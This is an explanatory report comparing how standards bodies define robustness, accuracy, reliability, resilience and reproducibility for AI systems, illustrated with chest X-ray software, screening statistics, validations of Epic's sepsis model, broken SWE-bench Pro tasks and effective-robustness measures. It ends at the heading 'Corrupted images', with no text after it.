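# Robustness of AI systems and how it differs from accuracy, reliability, resilience and reproducibility

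## How the main documents define the five properties

An AI system is robust when it keeps performing acceptably as its inputs, surroundings or users change, including when somebody is trying to make it fail. Governments, standards bodies and engineers ask for robustness in medical software, vehicles, chatbots and much else, usually alongside accuracy, reliability, resilience and reproducibility. These words overlap in everyday speech, but confusing them in a contract, test report or statute causes problems. For example, a hospital that wants software to keep working after it replaces its scanners gains little from a supplier's proof that the software was accurate on last year's images.

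No single authority defines the five properties. Several organisations have written definitions for their own purposes, borrowing from one another but making small changes of wording that alter what a system has to do. AI risk in general has a similar problem. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) report at least 74 classifications of AI risk and complain that regulators cannot readily compare different auditors' results. They work for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, and so have a commercial interest, but the differing definitions of the five properties support their complaint.

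### The basic vocabulary, on a chest X-ray

Some software flags suspicious chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those first. It relies on a *model*, the trained component that turns an input (an image) into an output (a score for how suspicious the image looks). Developers build the model from *training data*, here old X-rays labelled suspicious or clear, and then measure its performance on *test data*, X-rays that they held back. They keep the two sets separate because a model graded on the images it learned from could score well by memorising them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) include this separation in the definition of test data in their joint vocabulary standard 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022).

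The labels are called *ground truth*, although ISO/IEC notes that a label need not match the real-world value. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour in one of the old images and labelled the image clear, a model that also labels it clear counts as correct.

A hospital installs an *AI system*, which includes the model, the connection to the scanner, the software that crops and rescales the image, the score threshold for flagging an image, the radiologist's screen and a *fallback*. A fallback is a safer way of working, or of stopping, prepared for when normal operation fails. Here it might show every image in order of arrival. The supplier specifies the system for certain *operating conditions*, which cover the inputs, users, environment and connected services. For the X-ray software, these might be adult patients, two makes of scanner, a working hospital network and a radiologist who checks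 every flag. Suppose the hospital buys a third make of scanner, whose images are grainier than any in the training data. Engineers call the change in images a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use.

In this example, the five properties are easy to distinguish. Accuracy is how often the flags are right on a given set of images. Robustness is whether they stay right when the images come from the grainier scanner or someone has doctored them. Reliability is whether the system runs without failure for a given period, say a year of night shifts. Resilience is how much of the work survives when the server goes down, and how soon normal service returns. Reproducibility is whether a second team gets the supplier's figure when it reruns the supplier's test with the same images and settings. Few of the official definitions separate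 the properties in exactly this way.

### The European guidelines of 2019

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI set up by the European Commission, describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They set out seven requirements for it, including "technical robustness and safety".

The Expert Group ties that requirement to the prevention of harm. It wants developers to take a preventive approach to risk, so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm", in a passage reproduced by PANELFIT, a European project on data protection. This should also hold when the operating environment changes or when other agents, human or artificial, interact with the system adversarially. The passage describes robustness more as a programme for careful engineering than as a measurable property.

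The programme has four parts. Under *resilience to attack and security*, the Expert Group asks for protection against people who exploit weaknesses in the data, the model or the infrastructure. *Fallback plan and general safety* covers what the system does after something goes wrong. For example, it might switch to simple fixed rules, or halt until a human operator steps in. *Accuracy* is the ability to make correct judgements, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The fourth part, *reliability and reproducibility*, combines two largely unrelated ideas. A system is reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, while an AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions.

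Engineers would find that account of reliability odd because it includes neither a period of time nor a count of failures. Most other bodies call working properly across a range of inputs and situations robustness, so the Expert Group has in effect made robustness in the narrow sense a part of robustness in the broad sense.

The grouping changed in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment checklist published fifteen months later. It groups fallback plans with reliability and reproducibility, and gives general safety its own heading. PANELFIT's *Checklist* covers both attacks and accidents under resilience to attack and security. It includes a check there on how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments, which can arise without an attacker, for example when a new scanner is introduced.

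### Five other vocabularies

In the United States, the usual reference is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for all the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It places accuracy and robustness under that heading and groups resilience with security. NIST has announced that it is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

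Much of that wording comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a technical specification that covers information technology in general, not only AI. ISO/IEC compiled it from existing standards and sometimes kept two definitions for different domains where those standards disagreed. The specification lists fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness in alphabetical order, without ranking them. The British standards body BSI lists the specification as current and under review.

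The AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has a chapter on trustworthiness with headings for robustness, reliability and resilience, but not for accuracy or reproducibility. SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (July 2026), the Slovenian edition, contains the international text as corrected in December 2025. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the ISO/IEC committee on AI, gives the wording of the definitions but predates the correction.

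The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) writes for governments more than engineers. Its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* states that AI systems should function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", and that there should be ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

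Computer scientists had defined related terms well before any of these bodies turned to AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) starts from *dependability*, roughly the ability to deliver a service that one can justifiably trust. Reliability is one of its main attributes and means continuity of correct service. Robustness is a secondary attribute, meaning dependability with respect to faults that come from outside the system. Accuracy is not a separate attribute, because it is already part of correct service. That works for a payroll program, which can be checked against a specification, but less well for the X-ray software, since nobody can write down a rule that separates suspicious images from clear ones.

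| Source | Accuracy | Robustness | Reliability | Resilience | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Group, for the European Commission | Correct judgements, predictions, recommendations or decisions | The heading over all the rest, shared with safety | Works properly with a range of inputs and situations | Protection against attack; fallback is a separate item | Same behaviour when someone repeats an experiment under the same conditions |
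| NIST | Closeness to true or accepted values | Equated with generalizability: keeps its level of performance in a variety of circumstances | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Withstands adverse events or degrades safely; elsewhere, returns to normal function | No entry |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Closeness to true or accepted values | Keeps its level of performance under "a variety of" circumstances | Two definitions: consistent intended behaviour and results; performance without failure over a time interval | Two definitions: anticipates and adapts to, resists or quickly recovers from disruption; keeps its functions and degrades gracefully | No entry |
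| ISO/IEC 22989, as given by Jeon | No heading of its own | Keeps its level of performance under "any" circumstances | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Recovers quickly after an incident | No heading of its own |
| OECD | Not defined | Withstands or overcomes adverse conditions | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Avizienis and colleagues | Part of correct service | Dependability with respect to external faults | Continuity of correct service | Not a listed attribute | Not a listed attribute |

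### Where the definitions conflict

The most awkward conflict is that the Expert Group treats reliability as part of robustness, while ISO/IEC's quality models for AI treat robustness as part of reliability. A standard on assessing neural networks from ISO/IEC (2023) cites one such model, ISO/IEC 25059, in which robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability. Guidance on evaluating AI systems from ISO/IEC (2024) also lists robustness among the attributes of reliability, next to maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. A supplier who claims robustness in the Expert Group's sense is therefore also claiming accuracy, security and a fallback plan, whereas in the quality models' sense the same claim covers one part of reliability.

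The definitions also leave open how much change a robust system must cope with. ISO/IEC published both of its vocabularies in July 2022, and TS 5723 adopts the definition from 22989 with one recorded edit, changing "any" circumstances to "a variety of" circumstances. No real system can maintain its performance under "any" circumstances, since neither a person nor a machine can read a sufficiently blurred X-ray. But "a variety of" is too easy for a supplier to meet, since two makes of scanner are already a variety. Neither wording requires anyone to specify the circumstances.

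Software engineering has an older and different idea of robustness. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, who thought of it as the ability to "react appropriately to abnormal conditions". An appropriate reaction may be a refusal. If X-ray software specified for adults declines to score an image of a child, Meyer would call that robust, although the software has not maintained its performance. NIST asks that a system in an unexpected setting both perform as it does under expected uses and minimise harm to people. These two aims conflict in the case of the child's X-ray, and NIST leaves such trade-offs to whoever knows the context.

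NIST's heading for the definition, "robustness or generalizability", adds another difficulty, because in machine learning to generalise often means only to do well on new cases of a familiar kind. A model that correctly reads next month's patients on the same two scanners has generalised in this sense, but that doesn't show it would work on a third scanner. NIST evidently means the more demanding sense, but it also includes the idea under accuracy, where it asks for measures that hold beyond the training conditions. Scaramuzza counts generalizability as part of reliability and reserves robustness for adversarial conditions. NIST does nearly the reverse and lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail, as a security concern, so two teams could both report on "robustness" without having any tests in common.

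The documents differ on whether resilience means withstanding a disruption or recovering from one. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it only as recovery. TS 5723 has a definition for governance that joins anticipating, resisting and recovering with "or", so a system that resists well but recovers badly still qualifies. Its definition for systems omits recovery. It requires a system to stay intact and keep working when something changes inside or around it, with graceful degradation (a partial, controlled loss of function) where necessary. Apart from allowing graceful degradation, this definition is hard to distinguish from robustness. NIST adapts it but, one paragraph later, describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function. The OECD includes both withstanding and overcoming in its definition of robustness. A draft ISO/IEC vocabulary (2024) defines resilience as providing the required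 capability in adversity. The ambiguity also extends to law, since *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity duties as a requirement for resilience against performance disruptions.

Of these bodies, only the Expert Group has an entry for reproducibility. One likely reason is that reproducibility, as the Expert Group phrases it, is a property of an experiment. When a hospital buys software, the software itself can be reliable, but it is the evidence for its quality that can be reproduced. Standards that describe products therefore have little reason to mention reproducibility. Scientists do use the word, but in several competing senses.

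Accuracy is the least disputed of the five properties. NIST copies its definition word for word from ISO/IEC, which allows results to be compared with "the values accepted as being true" if the true values aren't known. The X-ray software has to be assessed this way, because in most cases the accepted value is another radiologist's opinion.

### Working definitions

From here on, the five words have these meanings:

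- *Accuracy* is how close outputs are to the true answers, or to the answers that people accept as true, on stated cases.
- *Robustness* is the ability to keep a stated level of performance when inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways.
- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions.
- *Resilience* is the ability to limit the loss of function in a disruption and to recover from it.
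- *Reproducibility* is the ability to obtain the same result again when someone repeats the stated conditions.

The word "stated" is repeated deliberately, because no one can judge whether a model is robust until someone specifies the pressure it is under. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published results for an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. The test measured whether the model would disclose an email address that appeared earlier in the text. It did so in 0% of trials with no prompting towards disclosure, 51% after one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three. The definition's weakness is that a supplier may specify very little pressure and call the result robust, so any claim of robustness is only as meaningful as the list of changes it covers.

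This report treats deliberate attack as one more way inputs can change, so a doctored X-ray is a test of robustness, whereas the Expert Group and NIST would classify it under security. The report includes attacks because the hospital wants to know whether the flag was right, and a grainy image and a doctored one can both make it wrong. It uses "resilience" only for cases where function has already suffered. Withstanding a change without loss therefore counts as robustness, which departs from the wording of TS 5723 but lets a tester measure the two properties separately.

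Other definitions of these properties are also defensible. An engineer who uses ISO/IEC's quality models can fairly argue that robustness is part of reliability, because software that fails with every new scanner is not performing "without failure". The engineer is right if the supplier's stated conditions include new scanners. If they don't, the software may count as reliable and still be useless with a new scanner, which is easier to see when robustness and reliability are separate terms.

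## How accuracy is defined and measured

In the broad sense, accuracy is closeness to the true or accepted answer. It has no unit of its own, so the measure depends on what the system produces. If software estimates the width of a tumour, a tester can report the average error in millimetres. If it sorts X-rays into suspicious and clear, each answer is either right or wrong, and the simplest measure is the share of outputs that match the reference answer. Computer scientists also call this share "accuracy". A system can score very well on this narrow metric and still be useless, so testers also use several others.

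### Counting errors in a screening programme

Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. The test flags 90% of ill people (its *sensitivity* or *recall*) and clears 95% of healthy people (its *specificity*). So it flags 90 of the 100 ill people and misses 10. It clears 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 495.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
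|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of ill people who test negative, here 10%. The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people who test positive, here 5%. Someone who has just tested positive needs to know the *precision*, or positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. It is this low because healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more than five times as many false positives as true positives.

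The test classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its accuracy in the narrow sense is about 95%. A system that never raised an alarm would score 99%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns that when a condition is rare, a model that puts every patient in the majority class has high accuracy but no clinical value.

One common remedy is the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

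F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the screening test this comes to about 0.26. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so high recall can't make up for poor precision. A system that never raises an alarm scores zero by convention.

Many systems produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more ill people but also raises more false alarms, so precision and recall both depend on the threshold. The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC, or AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every ill person scores higher than every healthy one.

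Specialists disagree about which of these metrics to report. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, a paper on F1 and related scores, says that both accuracy and AUROC can mislead when one class is rare. Its example is a study of screening for trisomy, a chromosome disorder, in which standard screening did well on both metrics despite poor sensitivity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC and rates both F1 and accuracy "inadvisable".

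The objection to F1 is that it weighs missed cases against false alarms by a fixed formula, regardless of how much harm each does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* suggests using *net benefit* instead, which accounts for those harms. Suppose a hospital is willing to investigate ten people to find one who is ill. It accepts nine false alarms for each true one, so the screening test's 495 false alarms cancel 55 of its 90 true ones, leaving a benefit of 35. A hospital willing to investigate only five people to find one who is ill accepts four false alarms for each true one. The 495 false alarms then cancel about 124 true ones, more than the 90 the test produced, so this hospital would do better not to screen at all.

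A ward cannot tell from AUROC how many alarms to expect, so a buyer needs precision and recall at the threshold it will use, even if AUROC is the better way to compare two models. AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated risks and actual rates.

### The same software in a different population

If the health service moves its screening test to a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the test flags 1,800 of 2,000 ill people and 400 of 8,000 healthy ones. Precision rises from 15% to 82%, although the software is unchanged. A supplier who tested in the clinic could therefore truthfully advertise 82% precision to a health service that would get 15% in its own screening.

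This calculation relies on the favourable assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. In practice they change too, because the ill people in a clinic may be at a later stage of the disease and easier to recognise. NIST therefore recommends that developers pair every accuracy measurement with a realistic test set, representative of expected use, and with details of the test method. Measured accuracy can depend heavily on that method, as a widely used medical product shows.

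### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

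Wong and colleagues reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. They measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the threshold Michigan Medicine used, the model raised alarms in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. It found only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Its accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of stays it classified correctly, was about 80%, compared with 93% for a system that never raised an alarm.

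Epic objected that the analysis left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Epic also called the threshold low and suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag a broad group of patients. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms but missed even more patients with sepsis, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, but it also implies that a hospital could not rely on Epic's published figures until it had done the tuning itself.

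Much of the gap came from the definition of a correct answer. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. However, a hospital buys such a model to learn of sepsis before its staff recognise it. Later researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs already reflected the staff's own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).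 Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they see symptoms, so a model that uses those orders can look accurate without giving them much new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection, and let hospitals tune the model on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed both versions through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version performed better at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Those thresholds ranged from 14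 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that used another's threshold could have caught a very different share of cases. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the original version as of August 2025.

The original version's AUROC in this later comparison ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at least at one site it did as well as Epic had once claimed. The 2021 Michigan result was therefore sound evidence about the model's accuracy at Michigan and a good reason for other hospitals to run their own tests, but it did not establish the model's accuracy everywhere.

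Even within one health system, a model's AUROC can depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version's scores for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for federal quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a public health surveillance definition. The number of encounters with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the definitions.

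Measured accuracy also depends on whether a model is graded per hospitalisation or per prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. They first graded one score per hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alarms for each true one. They then graded the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the false alarms rose to 24 for each true one.

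This is partly because the first method discards false alarms that a patient sets off well before developing sepsis. The hourly result is more realistic for a nurse who has to answer every alarm, but it depends on the researchers' choice of an eight-hour window. The drop may also differ in size at other hospitals. Dutta and colleagues, whose hospitals had trained the model on local records, still measured 0.84 when they graded individual predictions over eight hours.

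| Test | Version of the model | How testers identified sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own documents | First | Billing records, with onset at a clinician's intervention | 0.76–0.83 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | Surveillance criteria, or diagnostic codes with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | First | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, tuned locally | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 |
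| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | Three definitions in turn | 0.85–0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, one score per hospitalisation | Second, not tuned | Sepsis-3 | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, hour by hour | Second, not tuned | Sepsis-3 | 0.62 |

### Errors in the reference answers

All these tests treat the reference answer as correct. When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 definition to hospital records, they count a patient as a case only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians overlooked a patient with sepsis and the model raised an alarm, the test counts that alarm as false.

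Programming tests have a similar weakness, even though a computer marks them. SWE-bench Pro is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems for comparing models. In each task, a language model has to add a feature to a real software project, and hidden tests then check the result. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

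An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then examined the code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the whole set). Software engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 tasks and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Some tests failed working code over details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked too little and passed unfinished work. Some tasks had instructions that left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

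Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. The score alone can't show how many of those passes reflect working code.

OpenAI conducted the audit itself, with agents that ran on its own technology, and it sells models that compete on this benchmark. The engineers saw only the 286 tasks selected by the filter, so they would have missed any faults in other tasks, which could make the estimate too low. They could also read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more inclined to find faults. The audit contradicts OpenAI's own earlier advice, which helps the company's credibility. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench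 Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark, and the company has now withdrawn that recommendation.

Even if every question in a benchmark were sound, the set would still be only a sample of the possible questions. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely. If the 731 tasks were a random sample of such work, a score of 80.3% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. In the researchers' trials, which NIST's *New Report* summarises, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. These margins reflect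 only chance in the choice of questions, so they don't account for errors caused by broken ones.

Public questions can also end up in a model's training data. To prevent this, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. Keeping the data secret makes memorising harder, but it also stops outsiders from finding faulty questions, so NIST and the people who supply the data have to check for them.

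### Results by group

The screening test at the start of this discussion misses 10 of 100 ill people. If five of the 100 belong to a minority and the test misses all five, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. Only separate results for each group would show that the test missed every ill person in the minority, and NIST's voluntary framework says accuracy measurements "may" include such results.

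Tuttle and colleagues found a milder version of this. At an alarm threshold of 25, Epic's second model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% among patients under 34. That is 19 of 54 cases, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it would still be well short of 62%. Among patients over 69, the model caught 67% of cases but also raised an alarm for nearly a third of the patients in that age group who never developed sepsis.

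An audit that compared only AUROC would have missed the problem among younger patients, whose AUROC of 0.87 was slightly above the overall figure. The model ranked these patients well, but few of those with sepsis reached the common threshold. An audit by sex and race would also have missed the problem, because sensitivity varied by only about six points between the sexes and across racial groups. In 2026 Wong and colleagues did a fairness audit at their four health systems and found no group with disproportionately poor results, but they compared AUROC and typical scores, not the share of cases the model detected in each group.

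An average can conceal weaker performance even in a sizeable group. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of all sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher because two-thirds of the encounters were with people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and the model could easily rank most of them below patients who did. A hospital that wants early warning for the patients it admits should judge the model by the 0.75 figure.

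## How robustness is defined and measured

An accuracy figure describes how a system performs under the conditions of one test. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, did much better at some health systems than at others, although nobody had deliberately made the task harder. A robustness test changes the conditions on purpose and measures how much of the performance remains. Testers who choose different changes can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

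### The four parts of a robustness claim

A hospital cannot test a supplier's claim that its X-ray software is "robust" until the supplier specifies what that means. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a *robustness claim* as an assertion that specifies four things: a system, model or component; the behaviour it should keep; the changes under which it should keep that behaviour; and an acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as good enough. The paper's example is a claim that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity.

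For the X-ray software, a claim might be that the installed system, including the cropping software and the threshold for flags, catches at least 85% of suspicious images from the new scanner. If any part is missing, the supplier has room to pass the test without helping the hospital:

- If the claim doesn't identify the system, the supplier can test the model alone on images that a technician cropped by hand.
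- If it leaves out the behaviour, the supplier can report that specificity held up and not mention that sensitivity collapsed.
- If it leaves out the changes, a little artificial blur can stand in for the new scanner.
- If there is no acceptance criterion, even a sensitivity of 40% is compatible with the claim.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reach much the same conclusion by trying to make a vague definition precise. They start from the intuition that small changes in a robust model's input cause only small changes in its output. To apply this, a tester has to know which changes count as small, which outputs matter and how stable they must be, and the answers depend on where people use the system. The paper therefore separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what".

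A robust system keeps some measure of its performance stable when conditions change, and the right measure depends on the use. A filter that selects videos for children should keep its precision, because showing one harmful video is worse than withholding several harmless ones. A shop might prefer its shoplifting detector to keep its recall and put up with some false alarms. The relevant changes also depend on the use. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate manipulation, which may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

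Owotogbe and colleagues later compiled a longer list of what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements, including one that the audit define its claim, the boundary of the system and any exclusions. When they asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. This is weak support because only 8% of the people they invited responded, 57% of the respondents whose answers they used were aged 18 to 24, and about 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Statements that an audit should do something sensible are also hard to disagree with, and the researchers have not yet tried the list in a real audit.

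The survey revealed one omission. Two respondents raised the problem of models, data and services from other companies, which auditors often can't inspect. The researchers added a 44th requirement, that auditors identify these dependencies and state how the lack of access limits their conclusion. For example, if the X-ray supplier rents its model from another firm and that firm updates it, last month's evidence may not apply to the system the hospital now uses.

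### Drop, retained share and effective robustness

Many changes happen without anyone intending harm. A sensor gets dirty or starts to fail, the lighting changes, or a user misspells or rewords a question. Distribution shift is another such change, and the system itself can cause it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the example of film recommendations that gradually change viewers' tastes, so that the model's later data no longer resemble the data it learned from.

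The simplest way to measure the effect of such a change is the *absolute drop*, which is performance under ordinary conditions minus performance under changed ones. Some testers prefer the *retained share*, which is performance under changed conditions divided by performance under ordinary ones. Either measure can lead testers to pick the wrong system.

| | Accuracy, ordinary conditions | Accuracy, changed conditions | Absolute drop | Retained share |
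|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 84% |
| System B | 70% | 66% | 4 points | 94% |

System B loses less of its performance than System A and retains a larger share, but it is still worse because it gives fewer correct answers in changed conditions and far fewer in ordinary ones. In the extreme case, X-ray software that reports every image as normal has no drop at all, however bad the images become. An acceptance criterion should therefore set a minimum performance under the changed conditions as well as a maximum loss.

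The level alone doesn't show why System A reached 80%, which may simply be because it is a better model overall. The reason makes no difference to a hospital, but it matters to a developer who has added a technique meant to improve robustness and wants to know whether the technique did more than raise general accuracy.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called *effective robustness*. They tested 78 standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare such models. They compared each model's accuracy on the original test photographs with its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of that test set with new photographs. Every model did worse on the new photographs. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new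 photographs are not simply harder. A model's accuracy on the original set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the baseline, the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains that the tester finds β by converting the accuracies of a set of reference models with the logit function, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), and then fitting a straight line to the results. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95% to 97% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 52%. This suits accuracy scores because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove.

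Suppose the line predicts 89% on the shifted test for a model with System A's standard accuracy, and 57% for one with System B's. System A then has an effective robustness of −9 points and System B of +9. System B does better on the shifted test than other models of its standard accuracy, and a developer might want to find out why. A hospital should still buy System A, because it scores 80% on the shifted test and System B scores 66%.

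Taori and colleagues added a companion measure to address this limitation. *Relative robustness* is the shifted accuracy of a model with a given technique minus the shifted accuracy of the same model without it. A useful technique should improve both measures, and few do. In one of their tests, a model had to label the worst frame from a short stretch of video in which all the frames look nearly the same to a person. Models trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those of one common design had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The trained models did better on the difficult frames than their standard accuracy predicted, but the training had lowered that accuracy so much that they still labeled fewer of these frames correctly than untreated models did.

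Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. Most techniques for improving robustness gave no benefit on photographs with natural differences. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but it helped only a little. When models were tested on a different set of photographs, the notable gains among the more accurate models were between one and two points. One model trained on 300 million images from Google gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same images lost about a quarter of a point.

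CLIP, a later family of models trained on images and their captions, did much better on this measure. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that enlarging the training set without changing its composition raised accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the amount of data can't explain CLIP's advantage.

The measure depends on how well its baseline fits the standard models. For ImageNetV2 the line fits them almost exactly, but for one of the video sets the fit is noisier, so an advantage of a point or two means less there. No single line fits for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier model, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while scores climb steeply among more accurate models. The result depends heavily on which model the collectors used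 to pick the photographs.

### Corrupted images

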